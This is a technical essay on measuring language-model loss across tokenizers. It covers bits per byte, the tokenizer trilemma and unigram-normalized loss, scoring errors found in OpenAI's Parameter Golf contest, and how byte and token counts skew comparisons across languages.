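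The bias can make code completion much less accurate, because a prompt often stops in the middle of a word. Phan and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B on gaps in Python programs, in a format that makes the model continue directly from the cut. The model filled 45.0% of the gaps correctly at the first attempt when predicting tokens, and 63.9% when the same weights were converted to predict bytes. In one case the prompt ended in "odd_colla", and the correct continuation was "tz", for the Collatz sequence. The token-level version wrote "zt" instead, because the tokenizer splits *collatz* as coll·atz, with no boundary after *colla*. The conversion made little difference when prompts ended at a natural boundary. On two multiple-choice tests, the token-level and byte-level scores of three models differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

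Tokenization bias is a minor problem for loss measurements. A complete document with an end marker has a single canonical tokenization, so an ideal tokenized model and its byte-level equivalent give it the same probability. The two differ only when the evaluator cuts the text off partway. The token-based loss is then slightly too high, because the calculation leaves out texts in which a token spans the cut.

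The bias matters more in distillation, where developers train one model to imitate another's predictions. If the two models have different tokenizers, the developers need correct probabilities for the bytes inside tokens as well as for whole texts. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) shows that targets taken from a single segmentation are lower bounds on the full byte probabilities. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) gives the example of predicting the byte after *is*. Considering only what follows the token *is* leaves out longer tokens such as *isu* and *isk*. The paper adds an end-of-token marker to distinguish the complete token *is* from the beginning of *isu*.

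### Whether the gap can change a ranking

The reported losses of two tokenized models are both too high, so only the difference between their gaps affects the comparison. If neither gap exceeds 2%, the largest in Chirkova and colleagues' results, then marginal scoring cannot reverse a lead of more than about 2%. For English news and encyclopedia articles, where the gaps were mostly around half a percent or less, the threshold is lower. These errors are far smaller than the largest differences in token counts between tokenizers. But Gemma 3 27B's 1% lead over Mixtral 8x7B on WikiText-2 can't be treated as secure without measuring the gap for both models.

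Canonical scoring biases comparisons between tokenized and byte-level models in favor of the byte-level model. It overstates only the tokenized model's loss, because a vocabulary of just the 256 byte values gives each text exactly one token sequence, which makes canonical and marginal loss equal. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, marginal scoring would slightly reduce the byte-level models' advantage at equal size and slightly increase the tokenized models' advantage at equal compute. It could eliminate a byte-level lead of half a percent on ordinary prose, or of one or two percent on tweets or Basque.

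Some byte-level models can also represent the same text in more than one way. Bolmo groups bytes into patches, and its vocabulary contains every byte twice, once plain and once marked as the end of a patch. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) adds the probabilities of the two versions to get the probability of a byte. If an evaluator scored only one version, Bolmo's loss would also include the loss from predicting where patches end, which is not part of the text.

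## What dividing by bytes does not correct

Researchers often call bits per byte (BPB) "tokenizer-agnostic", as Meister (2026) does in *TokEval*, a study of how tokenizers affect the models trained with them. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) call it "directly comparable across tokenisers" in *Objective vs. Search*.

"Tokenizer-agnostic" can mean two things. It can mean that two tokenizer-model pairs get the same score whenever they give every text the same probability, however their tokenizers split it. Unlike loss per token, BPB has this property. The term can also mean that no model gains an advantage from its tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo's test of untrained models shows that BPB does not meet this condition.

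### Scoring models before any training

Their test uses models that guess uniformly among all V tokens in the vocabulary. Each token costs log₂ V bits, so the score is

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary makes each guess harder, which raises log₂ V, but it also cuts the text into fewer tokens, which lowers N/B. The two effects rarely cancel. In the earlier example of *ban*, *banana* and *bandana*, splitting the words into letters gives 16 tokens from a vocabulary of four. A uniform model needs 2 bits for each token, or 32 bits in total. The first merge leaves 11 tokens at 2.32 bits each, or 25.5 bits, and the second leaves 8 tokens at 2.58 bits each, or 20.7 bits. The model still guesses uniformly, but the tokenizer now contains information about which letters go together. A uniform guess among six tokens produces *ban* one time in six, compared with one time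 in 64 for three uniform guesses among four letters.

Before training, real networks assign nearly equal probability to every token. μP is a method of scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates so that settings found on a small model also suit a large one. Under μP, a new network's expected loss exceeds the uniform model's by s²/2 nats per token, where s² is the variance of the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. In one of Schaeffer and Koyejo's examples, the excess is 0.0045 bits per token, while the loss from uniform guessing is 15 bits per token.

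Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the uniform model's score on English web pages. They built a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer from 10 gigabytes of text and tested on another gigabyte. They made smaller vocabularies by stopping earlier in the same list of merges, so the tokenizers differed only in vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of the 256 byte values, the score is exactly 8 bits per byte. It falls to 3.24 at a vocabulary of 24,114, then rises to 3.93 at about a million. Near the minimum, each token takes 14.6 bits and doubling the vocabulary adds one more, so doubling lowers the score only if it removes more than 6.4% of the tokens. Early merges easily remove enough tokens because they join very common pairs, but later merges join rarer pairs and remove too few.

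The best vocabulary size for an untrained model depends heavily on the text:

| Text | Vocabulary with the lowest BPB | Lowest BPB | BPB at the largest vocabulary tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| Computer code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | none found | 3.21 | 3.21 |

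The largest vocabulary tested had 1,048,576 entries, except in Hindi, where it had 262,144. The Chinese score was lowest at the largest vocabulary. The Hindi score was lowest when tokens averaged about 3.5 bytes, which is roughly one Hindi letter.

The method of building the vocabulary also affects bits per byte. SuperBPE (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) first learns parts of words, like ordinary BPE. Once the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, it also allows merges across spaces, so *by the way* can become one token. The 200,000-entry tokenizers released with the paper average 4.46 bytes per token for BPE and 6.09 for one version of SuperBPE. Because the vocabularies are the same size, an untrained model that gives every token equal probability has the same loss per token with both, but SuperBPE needs fewer tokens for the same text. On Schaeffer and Koyejo's English text, this makes the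 untrained model's loss 0.88 bits per byte lower with SuperBPE. For comparison, the largest GPT-2 and GPT-3 models differed by 0.33 bits per byte on the Pile.

The advantage disappears if the tokenizer was not trained on data. Suppose it cuts text into blocks of k bytes and its vocabulary contains every possible block. Then V is 256 to the power k, and each token takes 8k bits. Since each token covers k bytes, the score is 8 bits per byte for any k.

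### The tokenizer trilemma

An obvious repair is to subtract each tokenizer's untrained score, so that every untrained model ends up at zero. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that this kind of repair always has a cost. They list three properties that one would want from a metric:

- The truth wins. With the tokenizer fixed, a model that gives texts their true probabilities gets a better expected score than a model that makes any other predictions.
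- Equal predictions tie. Two pairs that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models tie. Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

Their theorem, which they call the tokenizer trilemma, is that no metric has all three. It applies whenever two tokenizers are lossless, meaning that one can recover the exact text from the tokens, and their untrained models make different predictions. The proof assumes a metric in which the truth wins and equal predictions tie, then shows that the untrained models cannot tie:

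1. Take two such tokenizers, A and B, and imagine a source that produces texts with exactly the probabilities that the untrained model on A gives them. For this source, the untrained model on A is the truth.
2. Build another model on tokenizer A that copies the predictions of the untrained model on B. To set the probability of a next token, take all the texts that begin with the tokens so far, and find what share of B's probability for them belongs to texts that continue with that token. Multiplying these shares along a text gives back B's probability for the whole text.
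3. Because the truth wins, the untrained model on A gets a better score than the copy.
4. Because equal predictions tie, the copy gets the same score as the untrained model on B.
5. The untrained model on A therefore gets a better score than the untrained model on B.

The source in the first step produces random strings of tokens, which nobody uses to test language models, so one could require untrained models to tie only on real text. Schaeffer and Koyejo reply that neutrality should not depend on which text the evaluator chooses. BPB fails even the weaker requirement, since untrained models do not tie on any of the six real collections in the table. The theorem also covers every possible model, but a network of limited size might be unable to represent the copy in the second step.

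The common metrics have different combinations of the three properties:

| Metric | The truth wins | Equal predictions tie | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | yes | no | no |
| Bits per byte | yes | yes | no |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained model's bits per byte | yes | no | yes |
| Unigram-normalized loss | yes | no | yes, if "untrained" means knowing only token frequencies |

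BPB measures how many bits a tokenizer and model together need to store a text. Subtracting the untrained model's score measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, which depends on the tokenizer. A metric that gives equal scores to equal predictions and to all untrained models must also give the same score to some predictions that differ, and in the extreme case it gives every model the same score.

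The table assumes that the evaluator adds up the loss over all texts before dividing by their total bytes. If the evaluator instead computes BPB for each text and averages the results, and the texts differ in length, the best expected score goes to a model that overestimates the probability of short texts rather than one that matches the true distribution.

### The unigram-normalized loss

Roh, Oh and Lee (2020) proposed another way to remove the tokenizer's effect, in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*. They compare the model with a unigram model, which knows only how frequent each token is and ignores the context. As an average loss, the metric is

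$$L_u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{u(x_t)}$$

where u(x) is the frequency of token x. This is the model's loss per token minus the unigram model's loss per token, and it is negative when the model does better than the unigram model. If a token makes up one in a thousand tokens of the text and the model gives it a probability of 1/4, the model has a loss of 2 bits on it and the unigram model has about 10, a difference of −8. Roh and colleagues relate the average difference to mutual information, which here measures how much the context reveals about the next word.

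Roh and colleagues' main argument concerns words with interchangeable spellings. Suppose someone replaces every *film* in a text with *film1* or *film2*, chosen by tossing a coin. The model must now also predict the coin toss, so its loss on the word rises by one bit. But each new spelling is half as frequent as *film* was, so the unigram model's loss also rises by one bit, and the difference between the two losses stays the same. Roh and colleagues also removed rare words step by step from a model's 44,000-word vocabulary, and unigram-normalized perplexity changed less than ordinary perplexity. Normalization also reduces the credit a model gets for predicting common tokens. In Penn Treebank, one test sentence consists almost entirely of N, the stand-in for numbers. It has the second-lowest perplexity of all the test sentences but ranks 166th after normalization.

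In both arguments a text keeps the same number of tokens when the vocabulary changes. That is not so for tokenizers that split words into parts. Schaeffer and Koyejo rewrite the metric to show what happens then:

$$L_u = \frac{B}{N} \times \left[\text{BPB}_{\text{model}} - \text{BPB}_{\text{unigram}}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the model's lead over the unigram model in bits per byte. Multiplying it by bytes per token turns it back into an average over tokens, and researchers had adopted bits per byte to avoid exactly this kind of average. The unigram model's own score also changes with the tokenizer. Suppose that a good model needs 12 bits for *ban*, *banana* and *bandana*, however the tokenizer splits them, and that the token frequencies come from these three words:

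| Tokenizer | Tokens | Unigram model's total, in bits | Model's total, in bits | Model's bits per byte | Unigram-normalized loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 16 | 28.0 | 12 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| After the first merge | 11 | 19.7 | 12 | 0.75 | −0.70 |
| After the second merge | 8 | 15.2 | 12 | 0.75 | −0.41 |

The predictions are the same in every row, but the unigram-normalized loss is best for single letters and worst for the longest tokens. Each merge moves some context inside a token. Once *ban* is a single token, the unigram model no longer predicts its letters separately, so it improves and the good model's advantage over it shrinks. Dividing by fewer tokens has the opposite effect, but here that effect is too small to offset the unigram model's improvement.

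Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the unigram-normalized loss in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* to predict the best vocabulary size for a model, and called it "vocabulary-insensitive". When they varied only the vocabulary, models with higher loss per token tended to do better on seven tests, because larger vocabularies raise the loss per token even when they improve the model. Lower unigram-normalized loss, by contrast, went with better test results. This shows that the unigram-normalized loss is a better metric than loss per token, but the comparison did not include BPB or bits per character (BPC).

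Tao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.989 across their models between unigram-normalized loss and BPC, which is a constant multiple of BPB on a single text. The range of model sizes could explain this correlation. The models had between 33 million and 1.13 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary, and larger models do better on both metrics. This produces a high correlation even if the metrics disagree about every choice of vocabulary.

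Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published graph and grouped them by model size. Within the groups, the correlation between BPC and unigram-normalized loss ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When they subtracted each group's average from both metrics and pooled the groups, the correlation was 0.057. Each of the six groups has only about nine points, so the within-group correlations are imprecise. At every model size, however, BPC was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest at a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128. A researcher using these runs to choose a vocabulary would therefore make a different choice depending on the metric.

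### Whether the head start is a distortion

If the purpose is to store text, the tokenizer's advantage is real. With a vocabulary of 24,114, a tokenizer paired with an untrained model could compress English web pages to about 40% of their original size. This compression relies on information from the text used to build the tokenizer. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's words, "the model has learned nothing, but the tokenizer-model pair has." They also cite theoretical work on artificial sources in which each symbol depends on the ones just before it. On some of these sources, a network trained on single characters learns little more than character frequencies, but with a suitable tokenizer even a unigram model comes close to the lowest possible loss.

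BPB is also appropriate for comparing models from two companies, because this is a comparison of pairs. The head start becomes a distortion when a researcher wants to attribute a difference in BPB to the network's design or training data. The safest solution is to give both models the same tokenizer, as Magnusson and colleagues (2024) recommended in *Paloma*, a collection of texts for measuring loss. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, Magnusson and colleagues considered dividing by bytes only a partial correction.

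The size of the distortion also depends on how long the head start lasts. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same amount of computation, one using BPE and the other SuperBPE. If the SuperBPE model had kept the lead it had before training, it would have finished almost a full bit per byte ahead. It finished slightly behind, at 0.7482 bits per byte against 0.7465, although it did better on most of 30 benchmarks. Its longer tokens also let it train on about 41% more text with the same computation, which should have helped it. The BPE model had evidently learned the common phrases that were built into the SuperBPE vocabulary.

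Subtracting the untrained scores would make the comparison between these two models misleading. The BPE model started much further behind and finished level, so its improvement would be about 0.9 bits per byte larger. That difference correctly measures how much more the BPE model improved, but it doesn't show which model predicts text better.

The head start may matter more in short experiments. Liu and colleagues also trained models with 680 million and 1.9 billion parameters for different lengths of time. The SuperBPE models had lower BPB than BPE models of the same size after short training but higher BPB after long training, and the gap widened as training went on. A fading head start could explain this, but the experiment can't separate it from another possible cause. The SuperBPE models saw more text for the same computation, and extra text helps most when a model has seen little.

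Meister avoided this problem by training models on the same documents. The models had 1.27 billion parameters, and the tokenizers built for the study all had about 128,000 entries. When vocabularies are the same size, untrained models rank purely by bytes per token, with longer tokens giving lower BPB. If this head start lasted through training, the rank correlation between bytes per token and BPB would be close to −1. On held-out text similar to the training data, it was −0.32, too weak to be statistically significant. On translated sentences, it was −0.51 in the 31 training languages and +0.24 across all 215 languages of the collection. In the training languages, a measure of how evenly a text uses the vocabulary predicted BPB much better, with a correlation of −0.80.

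The scores after training were also close together. Over all 215 languages, the 19 models with ordinary BPE tokenizers scored between 2.618 and 2.657 bits per byte. Five models with UnigramLM tokenizers, which start with a large vocabulary and remove the less useful entries, scored between 2.666 and 2.687. The highest score is less than 3% above the lowest, but the two groups do not overlap, so the method of building the vocabulary still seems to have an effect after training, and an effect of this size could decide a close comparison.

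*Compute Optimal Tokenization* also gives little support to the idea that longer tokens keep their advantage. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo's summary, loss was lowest at about four bytes per token, and the best length fell slowly as training compute grew. The paper's lead author, Tomasz Limisiewicz, responded to their criticism by defending BPB on held-out text. He described it as an imperfect but useful early signal that allows "meaningful comparison across tokenizers".

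Tokenizers can still change what a trained model predicts. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues (2025), who found that giving a string its own token, instead of splitting it in two, can multiply the probability a model assigns to it by as much as 17. A 17-fold increase would lower the loss on the string by about 4 bits. BPB should include this effect, because the model and tokenizer together predict the string better.

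The tokenizer's effect is harder to isolate among released models. Tan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between bytes per token and compressed size across their 80 models, after adjusting both for the number of parameters. It was close to zero for computer science papers (0.002) and biology preprints (0.025), but −0.24 for English encyclopedia articles and −0.53 for those in other languages. Models with longer tokens therefore tended to compress the encyclopedia articles better. The tokenizer may not be the cause, because a company that wants its model to work well in many languages is likely both to build a tokenizer with longer tokens for them and to train the model on more text in those languages.

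## Errors in preparing the text, counting the bytes and setting the context

Bits per byte (BPB) is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes, and both numbers come from software with many settings. An evaluator has to prepare the text, decide where to put special tokens, divide the text into windows that fit the model's context length, and count the bytes. A mistake at any of these steps can change BPB by more than the difference between two competing models.

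Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI held in 2026, left a public record of such mistakes. Participants tried to train the model with the lowest BPB on a fixed set of web pages. OpenAI's contest terms (2026) limited the weights and training code to 16 megabytes combined, and training to ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Participants could use their own tokenizers. They posted their entries on GitHub as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project), so anyone could inspect the code and comment on it.

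In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analyzed all 2,037 pull requests. Over six weeks, the best verified score fell from 1.2244 BPB, for OpenAI's starting model, to 1.058. More than half of this improvement came in the first five days, partly because participants changed how they scored their models. Participants claimed much lower scores for many entries, but OpenAI had verified only 61 of the 1,478 scores that Paudel and Sheshappanavar collected.

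### Changing the text before the model reads it

The contest's standard tokenizers normalized the text with NFKC before splitting it. NFKC is a Unicode standard that replaces variants of a character with one common form, so ² becomes 2. The tokenizers also merged repeated spaces and turned line breaks into spaces. *Custom Casefold Tokenizer* (mikeapedia, 2026) counts 4,964 Unicode characters that NFKC replaces, including 20 that all become a plain D. A model that reads only normalized text never has to predict which variant the writer used.

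mikeapedia's own entry also converted all text to lower case. This freed vocabulary entries that the tokenizer had spent on pairs such as *the* and *The*, and the entry scored 1.0668 BPB, an improvement of 0.0116 over a comparable model. Another participant, samacqua, objected that the lowercase text was simply easier to predict, and estimated by how much. The validation text had about 40 million tokens and 150 million bytes. If 5% of the tokens contained a capital, and no longer having to predict it saved one bit each time, the total saving would be 2 million bits, or 0.013 BPB.

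mikeapedia replied that a model can usually predict capitals from context, which would reduce the saving to between 0.004 and 0.010 BPB, and that NFKC also makes text easier to predict. Even the lowest of these estimates accounts for a third of the reported gain. samacqua's extreme example was a tokenizer that turns every character into *a*, which would make the text trivial to predict.

Lowercasing the text can distort the loss per byte even when the byte count is correct. An English letter takes one byte whether it is uppercase or lowercase, so the denominator stays the same, but the total loss no longer includes the bits needed to predict capitals. A compressor built on the model could not restore the original file without storing the capitalization separately.

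According to a participant's history of the contest, *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, the organizers ruled out lowercasing. A tokenizer called CaseOps kept most of the benefit of lowercasing without losing information. It writes "The NASA launched" in lower case, but puts one marker before *the* for an initial capital and another before *nasa* for full capitals. The model has to predict these markers, so capitalization still contributes to its loss.

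Researchers sometimes alter test text to undo earlier changes. Older test sets such as WikiText-2 have spaces before punctuation and a marker in place of rare words. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), reported that this marker occurred only 26 times in the model's 40 billion bytes of training text. The GPT-2 team therefore wrote "de-tokenizers", programs that removed as many of these artifacts as possible. This lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, a large change given its published perplexity of 18.34 on WikiText-2. The programs were reversible, so the loss still covered all the information in the original file. But comparing GPT-2's score with that of a model tested on the unmodified file would favor GPT-2.

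### Start markers

A text's first token has nothing before it, so an evaluator must either leave it unscored or put a special start marker in front of it. Alibaba's Qwen tokenizer adds no marker by default. *The Right Byte First* (2026), a paper on byte-level models, measured the effect of adding one to each of 51 sentences. The loss on the tokens after the first rose by 74.2%, possibly because the model had rarely seen the marker in that position during training. The effect is probably smaller in long documents, where the model has much more context.

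Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. Putting a document separator at the start of each text changed the difference between their two models by at most 0.001 BPB. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that the evaluation code in the Parameter Golf contest mishandled start markers when a document began near the edge of a block. Participants corrected this error only in the last phase of the contest.

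### How much text the model can see

Models predict better when they have more preceding text, but they can process only a limited number of tokens at once. The simplest way to score a long text is to cut it into separate blocks. With the contest's blocks of 1,024 tokens, the first token of each block had almost no context, and the average token had about 512 tokens before it.

A sliding window gives nearly every token a long context. The evaluator feeds the model 1,024 tokens but scores only the last 64, then moves the window forward by 64 tokens and repeats. Every scored token then has at least 960 tokens before it, except at the start of the text. This takes 16 times as many passes through the model as scoring separate blocks. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, it lowered BPB by 0.032 without any change to the model, almost a fifth of the verified record's total fall. The lower score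 is a fair measure of what the model can do with a full window, but comparing it with another model's score on separate blocks would be misleading.

Setting the context window in tokens gives a model with longer tokens more text as context, which may have helped Gemma against Mixtral on WikiText-2. A window of 1,024 tokens covers about 6,200 bytes with the SuperBPE tokenizer described earlier, and about 4,600 with the ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer of the same size.

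Maliyawala and Lisal showed that this can reverse a ranking. They trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes. One read bytes in groups of four, in sequences of 2,048 bytes. The other used a BPE vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in sequences of 512 tokens. Those 512 tokens covered about 1,700 bytes of ordinary text but only 900 bytes of computer code. The researchers then compared the same two trained models on code under four rules for setting the context:

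| Rule | Byte model's average context | BPE model's average context | Lower BPB on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bytes for both models | 900 bytes | 900 bytes | BPE model, by 0.056 |
| At most 1,760 bytes, and 512 tokens for the BPE model | 1,630 bytes | 900 bytes | Too close to call |
| Each model's own training length | 1,866 bytes | 900 bytes | Byte model, by 0.024 |
| Fixed windows of 2,048 bytes | same windows | same windows | Byte model, by 0.174 |

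The last rule is unfair to the BPE model, even though both models get the same windows. A window of 2,048 bytes of code takes an average of 1,154 BPE tokens, more than twice the length the BPE model had trained on. Its score worsened from 0.600 to 0.843 BPB because models often predict badly beyond their training length.

Maliyawala and Lisal treat the first rule as their main test, but acknowledge that it may disadvantage the byte model, which had trained on longer contexts. The first rule compares how well the models use the same text, and the third compares them as they were built. Because the models stayed the same while the rule changed, the study is strong evidence about the effect of context. It says less about byte models in general, for which it is weak evidence, since it covers one pair of models that also differed in how their initial weights were set.

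### Counting the bytes

The contest's evaluation code calculated the number of bytes by looking up each token's length in a table and adding the lengths, instead of counting the bytes in the original file. A mistake in the table therefore changed the score of every model that used it.

One entry reported 0.9485 BPB with Scylla, a custom tokenizer with 998 tokens. andrewbaggio1 (2026), in *Scylla Tokenizer Byte Accounting Audit*, found that its table gave a length of three bytes to 27 tokens that each stood for a single byte. The auditor corrected the table, rebuilt the validation tokens from the source documents, and trained the model again with the entry's own code. The new score was 1.1289 BPB. The audit's comparison, which gives the original score as 0.9491, makes it possible to work out the total loss and the number of bytes behind each result:

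| | Original entry | Corrected rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, in nats | 1.928 | 1.916 |
| Tokens | 62,363,648 | 62,609,408 |
| Total loss, in bits | about 173.5 million | about 173.1 million |
| Bytes counted | about 182.8 million | about 153.3 million |
| Bits per byte | 0.9491 | 1.1289 |

The total losses are almost equal, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of bytes. The 27 tokens explain only part of it, since andrewbaggio1 estimated that they made the score look about 4% better, whereas the byte count fell by 16%. In *Using Scylla*, the tokenizer's developers accepted the criticism and described two broader faults. Their table gave each token a fixed length, although the number of bytes a token produced could depend on its neighbours, and their validation text differed from the official one. It is unclear how much each fault contributed. With the corrected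 count, Scylla did no better than the contest's standard tokenizer, whose best comparable entries scored about 1.11 to 1.12.

anmarhindi (2026), in *Lock-In Byte Mixer*, made a simpler mistake with the CaseOps tokenizer. Each of its capitalization markers takes three bytes in UTF-8, and the entry counted those bytes even though the markers do not occur in the original text. It therefore divided by 164,594,398 bytes instead of 151,074,309. For one of its three training runs, the calculation was

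$$\frac{47{,}851{,}520 \times 2.3353}{\ln 2 \times 164{,}594{,}398} \approx 0.979
\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad
\frac{47{,}851{,}520 \times 2.3353}{\ln 2 \times 151{,}074{,}309} \approx 1.067$$

where 47,851,520 is the number of tokens and 2.3353 is the loss per token in nats. The correction turned an apparent record into a score 0.006 BPB worse than the best accepted entry at the time. It also changed the estimated value of the entry's new technique. anmarhindi had credited the technique with an improvement of 0.122 BPB, but had used the correct byte count for the score without it and the inflated count for the score with it. With the correct count for both, the improvement was 0.034. Another participant, codemath3000, noticed the two different byte counts in the training logs, and anmarhindi published a correction the next day.

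A third entry counted some spaces twice. According to a participant's note in the discussion of mikeapedia's entry, this made the byte count about 14% too large, and the true score was between 1.16 and 1.18 rather than 1.017.

All three errors made the models look better. This may be partly because participants have more reason to look for a bug when a score is disappointing than when it appears to be a record. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that most participants used coding agents, which sometimes copied invalid ideas from entries with unusually good scores. *BPB Byte-Count Audit Tool* describes a program that checks an entry's code for three known errors in the length table. When its developer ran it on ten leading entries in April, six had correct tables, and the program could not read the other four because their code was compressed.

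### Probabilities that add up to more than one

A score based on invalid probabilities is also wrong, even if the byte count is correct. Several entries combined a language model with PPM, a classical compression method that predicts the next byte by counting which bytes followed similar sequences earlier in the text. This required participants to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities. As *Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* explains, some produced invalid probabilities by assigning p^(1/n) to each byte of an n-byte token with probability p.

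Suppose four two-byte tokens begin with different letters and each has a probability of 1/4. Each of the four letters then gets a probability of 1/2, the square root of 1/4, so their probabilities add up to 2. Multiplying the values for both bytes of a token still gives 1/4, so the error doesn't affect the language model's own loss. But when the program mixes these inflated values with PPM's predictions, the loss can be far lower than any valid set of probabilities would give. Entries that used this method claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0.

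The error casts doubt on one of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's main findings. They compared 429 submissions with scores below 1.10 and found that most techniques made little difference. The clearest exception was mixing in predictions from counts of short sequences, which was associated with scores 0.080 BPB lower. They excluded 48 scores below 0.9, which they attributed to validation text in the training data, but most of the remaining scores were unverified. The mixing error probably affected some of them, so the real benefit may be smaller, perhaps closer to the 0.034 that anmarhindi measured after the correction.

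Some entries' training data included validation text. *Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* traces this to a widely copied script that reserved only 10,000 documents for validation by default. The official validation set had 50,000, so the other 40,000 ended up in the training data. Several last-day entries, with scores as low as 1.043, were disqualified for this reason.

### Averages and documents that do not fit

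Even when the losses and byte counts are correct, the way the evaluator combines them can change which model ranks better. Suppose a collection contains a document of 1,000 bytes and another of 9,000. Model A scores 1.2 BPB on the short document and 0.8 on the long one, while model B scores 0.9 on both. Dividing the total bits by the total bytes gives 0.84 for A and 0.90 for B, so A has the lower loss. Averaging the two documents' scores gives 1.00 for A and 0.90 for B, so B has the lower loss. The first method measures how well each model compresses the whole collection, and the second measures how well it does on a typical document.

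When a document is too long for the model's window, the loss should be divided by only the bytes the model scored. If a model reads only the first 4,000 bytes of a 10,000-byte document and has a loss of 3,600 bits on them, its score is 0.9 BPB. Dividing by the full length would give 0.36. Meister avoids this error by multiplying the document's original length by the fraction of the text that the model scored. Each score is then correct for the part it covers, but two models with different tokenizers may still have read different amounts of the document.

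### Controls that work

The safest byte count comes from the original file, before any normalization or tokenization. Meister uses this count because decoding the tokens does not always return the original text, so the decoded byte count could differ between tokenizers. Scylla's developers required three counts to agree: the bytes in the official validation text, the bytes in the decoded tokens, and the sum from the length table. For the corrected tokenizer, all three were 151,080,891 bytes across 50,000 documents.

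Decoding every document and comparing it with the original also shows whether a tokenizer loses information. An early version of the repaired Scylla reproduced 187 of 200 sample documents exactly. Most of the 13 failures involved characters outside the basic English set, such as the Turkish *İ*, so a test on plain English would have missed them.

To equalize context, Maliyawala and Lisal extended each window to the left until it reached either 512 BPE tokens or 2,048 bytes, and started the byte model's window at the same byte. A simpler method is to cut every document short enough to fit every model's window. The evaluator has to count the tokens in each document with every tokenizer and cut all copies at the same byte, because a length based on the average number of bytes per token may still be too long for some documents. In Maliyawala and Lisal's code sample, the average 2,048-byte window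 took 1,154 tokens, but one took 1,604.

Evaluators should also report whether they added a start marker, and check that processing several texts together does not change the results. *The Right Byte First* found that batching texts changed the loss on a text by up to 41 bits for one version of Bolmo, the byte-level model that groups bytes into patches. Running each text separately removed the problem. For researchers who train their own models, *Paloma* recommends using the same tokenizer, the same order of training data and the same method of dividing documents into model inputs, and removing test text from the training data.

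Readers can check a published BPB score if it comes with the loss per token and the number of tokens. Multiplying these two numbers, then dividing by ln 2 and by the BPB, gives the number of bytes the evaluator used, which should be the same for every model tested on the same text. For the Scylla entry that andrewbaggio1 audited, the result is about 183 million bytes, some 21% more than the validation text contained.

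## Comparing loss across languages and scripts

Bits per byte (BPB) lets researchers compare models on one text because every model's loss has the same denominator. The denominator differs across languages because a text and its translation rarely have the same number of bytes. Their character and token counts usually differ too, and the choice of unit affects which languages appear to have lower loss.

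In OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the announcement of a model with a new tokenizer, one greeting appears in 20 languages with its token counts. The English version starts "Hello, my name is GPT-4o" and goes on for another sentence. Suppose a model predicts the English, Russian and Chinese versions equally well, with a total loss of 80 bits on each:

| | English | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
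| Characters | 82 | 76 | 34 |
| Bytes | 82 | 133 | 84 |
| Tokens, older tokenizer | 27 | 39 | 34 |
| Tokens, GPT-4o's tokenizer | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Bits per character | 0.98 | 1.05 | 2.35 |
| Bits per byte | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Bits per token, older tokenizer | 2.96 | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| Bits per token, GPT-4o's tokenizer | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.33 |

English has the lowest loss per character but the highest loss per byte. Russian has the lowest loss per token with the older tokenizer and the highest with the newer one. These rankings result only from dividing the loss by different counts of characters, bytes or tokens.

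Bits per character (BPC) penalizes Chinese because each character carries more meaning, so a sentence needs fewer of them. BPB flatters Russian, whose letters take two bytes each, but it hardly flatters Chinese. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, yet the greeting needs so few of them that its length in bytes is close to the English. (With full-width commas and exclamation mark, which are usual in Chinese, it would be 90 bytes instead of 84.)

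### Byte premiums and token premiums

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define the byte premium of a language as the number of bytes it needs for some content, divided by the number English needs for the same content. It is the product of two ratios:

$$\text{byte premium} = \frac{\text{bytes per character in the language}}{\text{bytes per character in English}} \times \frac{\text{characters in the translation}}{\text{characters in the English text}}$$

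For the greeting, this gives 1.75 × 0.93 = 1.62 for Russian and 2.47 × 0.41 = 1.02 for Chinese. On a large collection of translated sentences, Arnett and colleagues measured premiums of 1.05 for German, 1.47 for Arabic, 1.82 for Russian, 2.37 for Hindi and 5.10 for Burmese. A model that needed the same number of bits for a Burmese text as for its English translation would therefore have a BPB about one-fifth as high in Burmese as in English.

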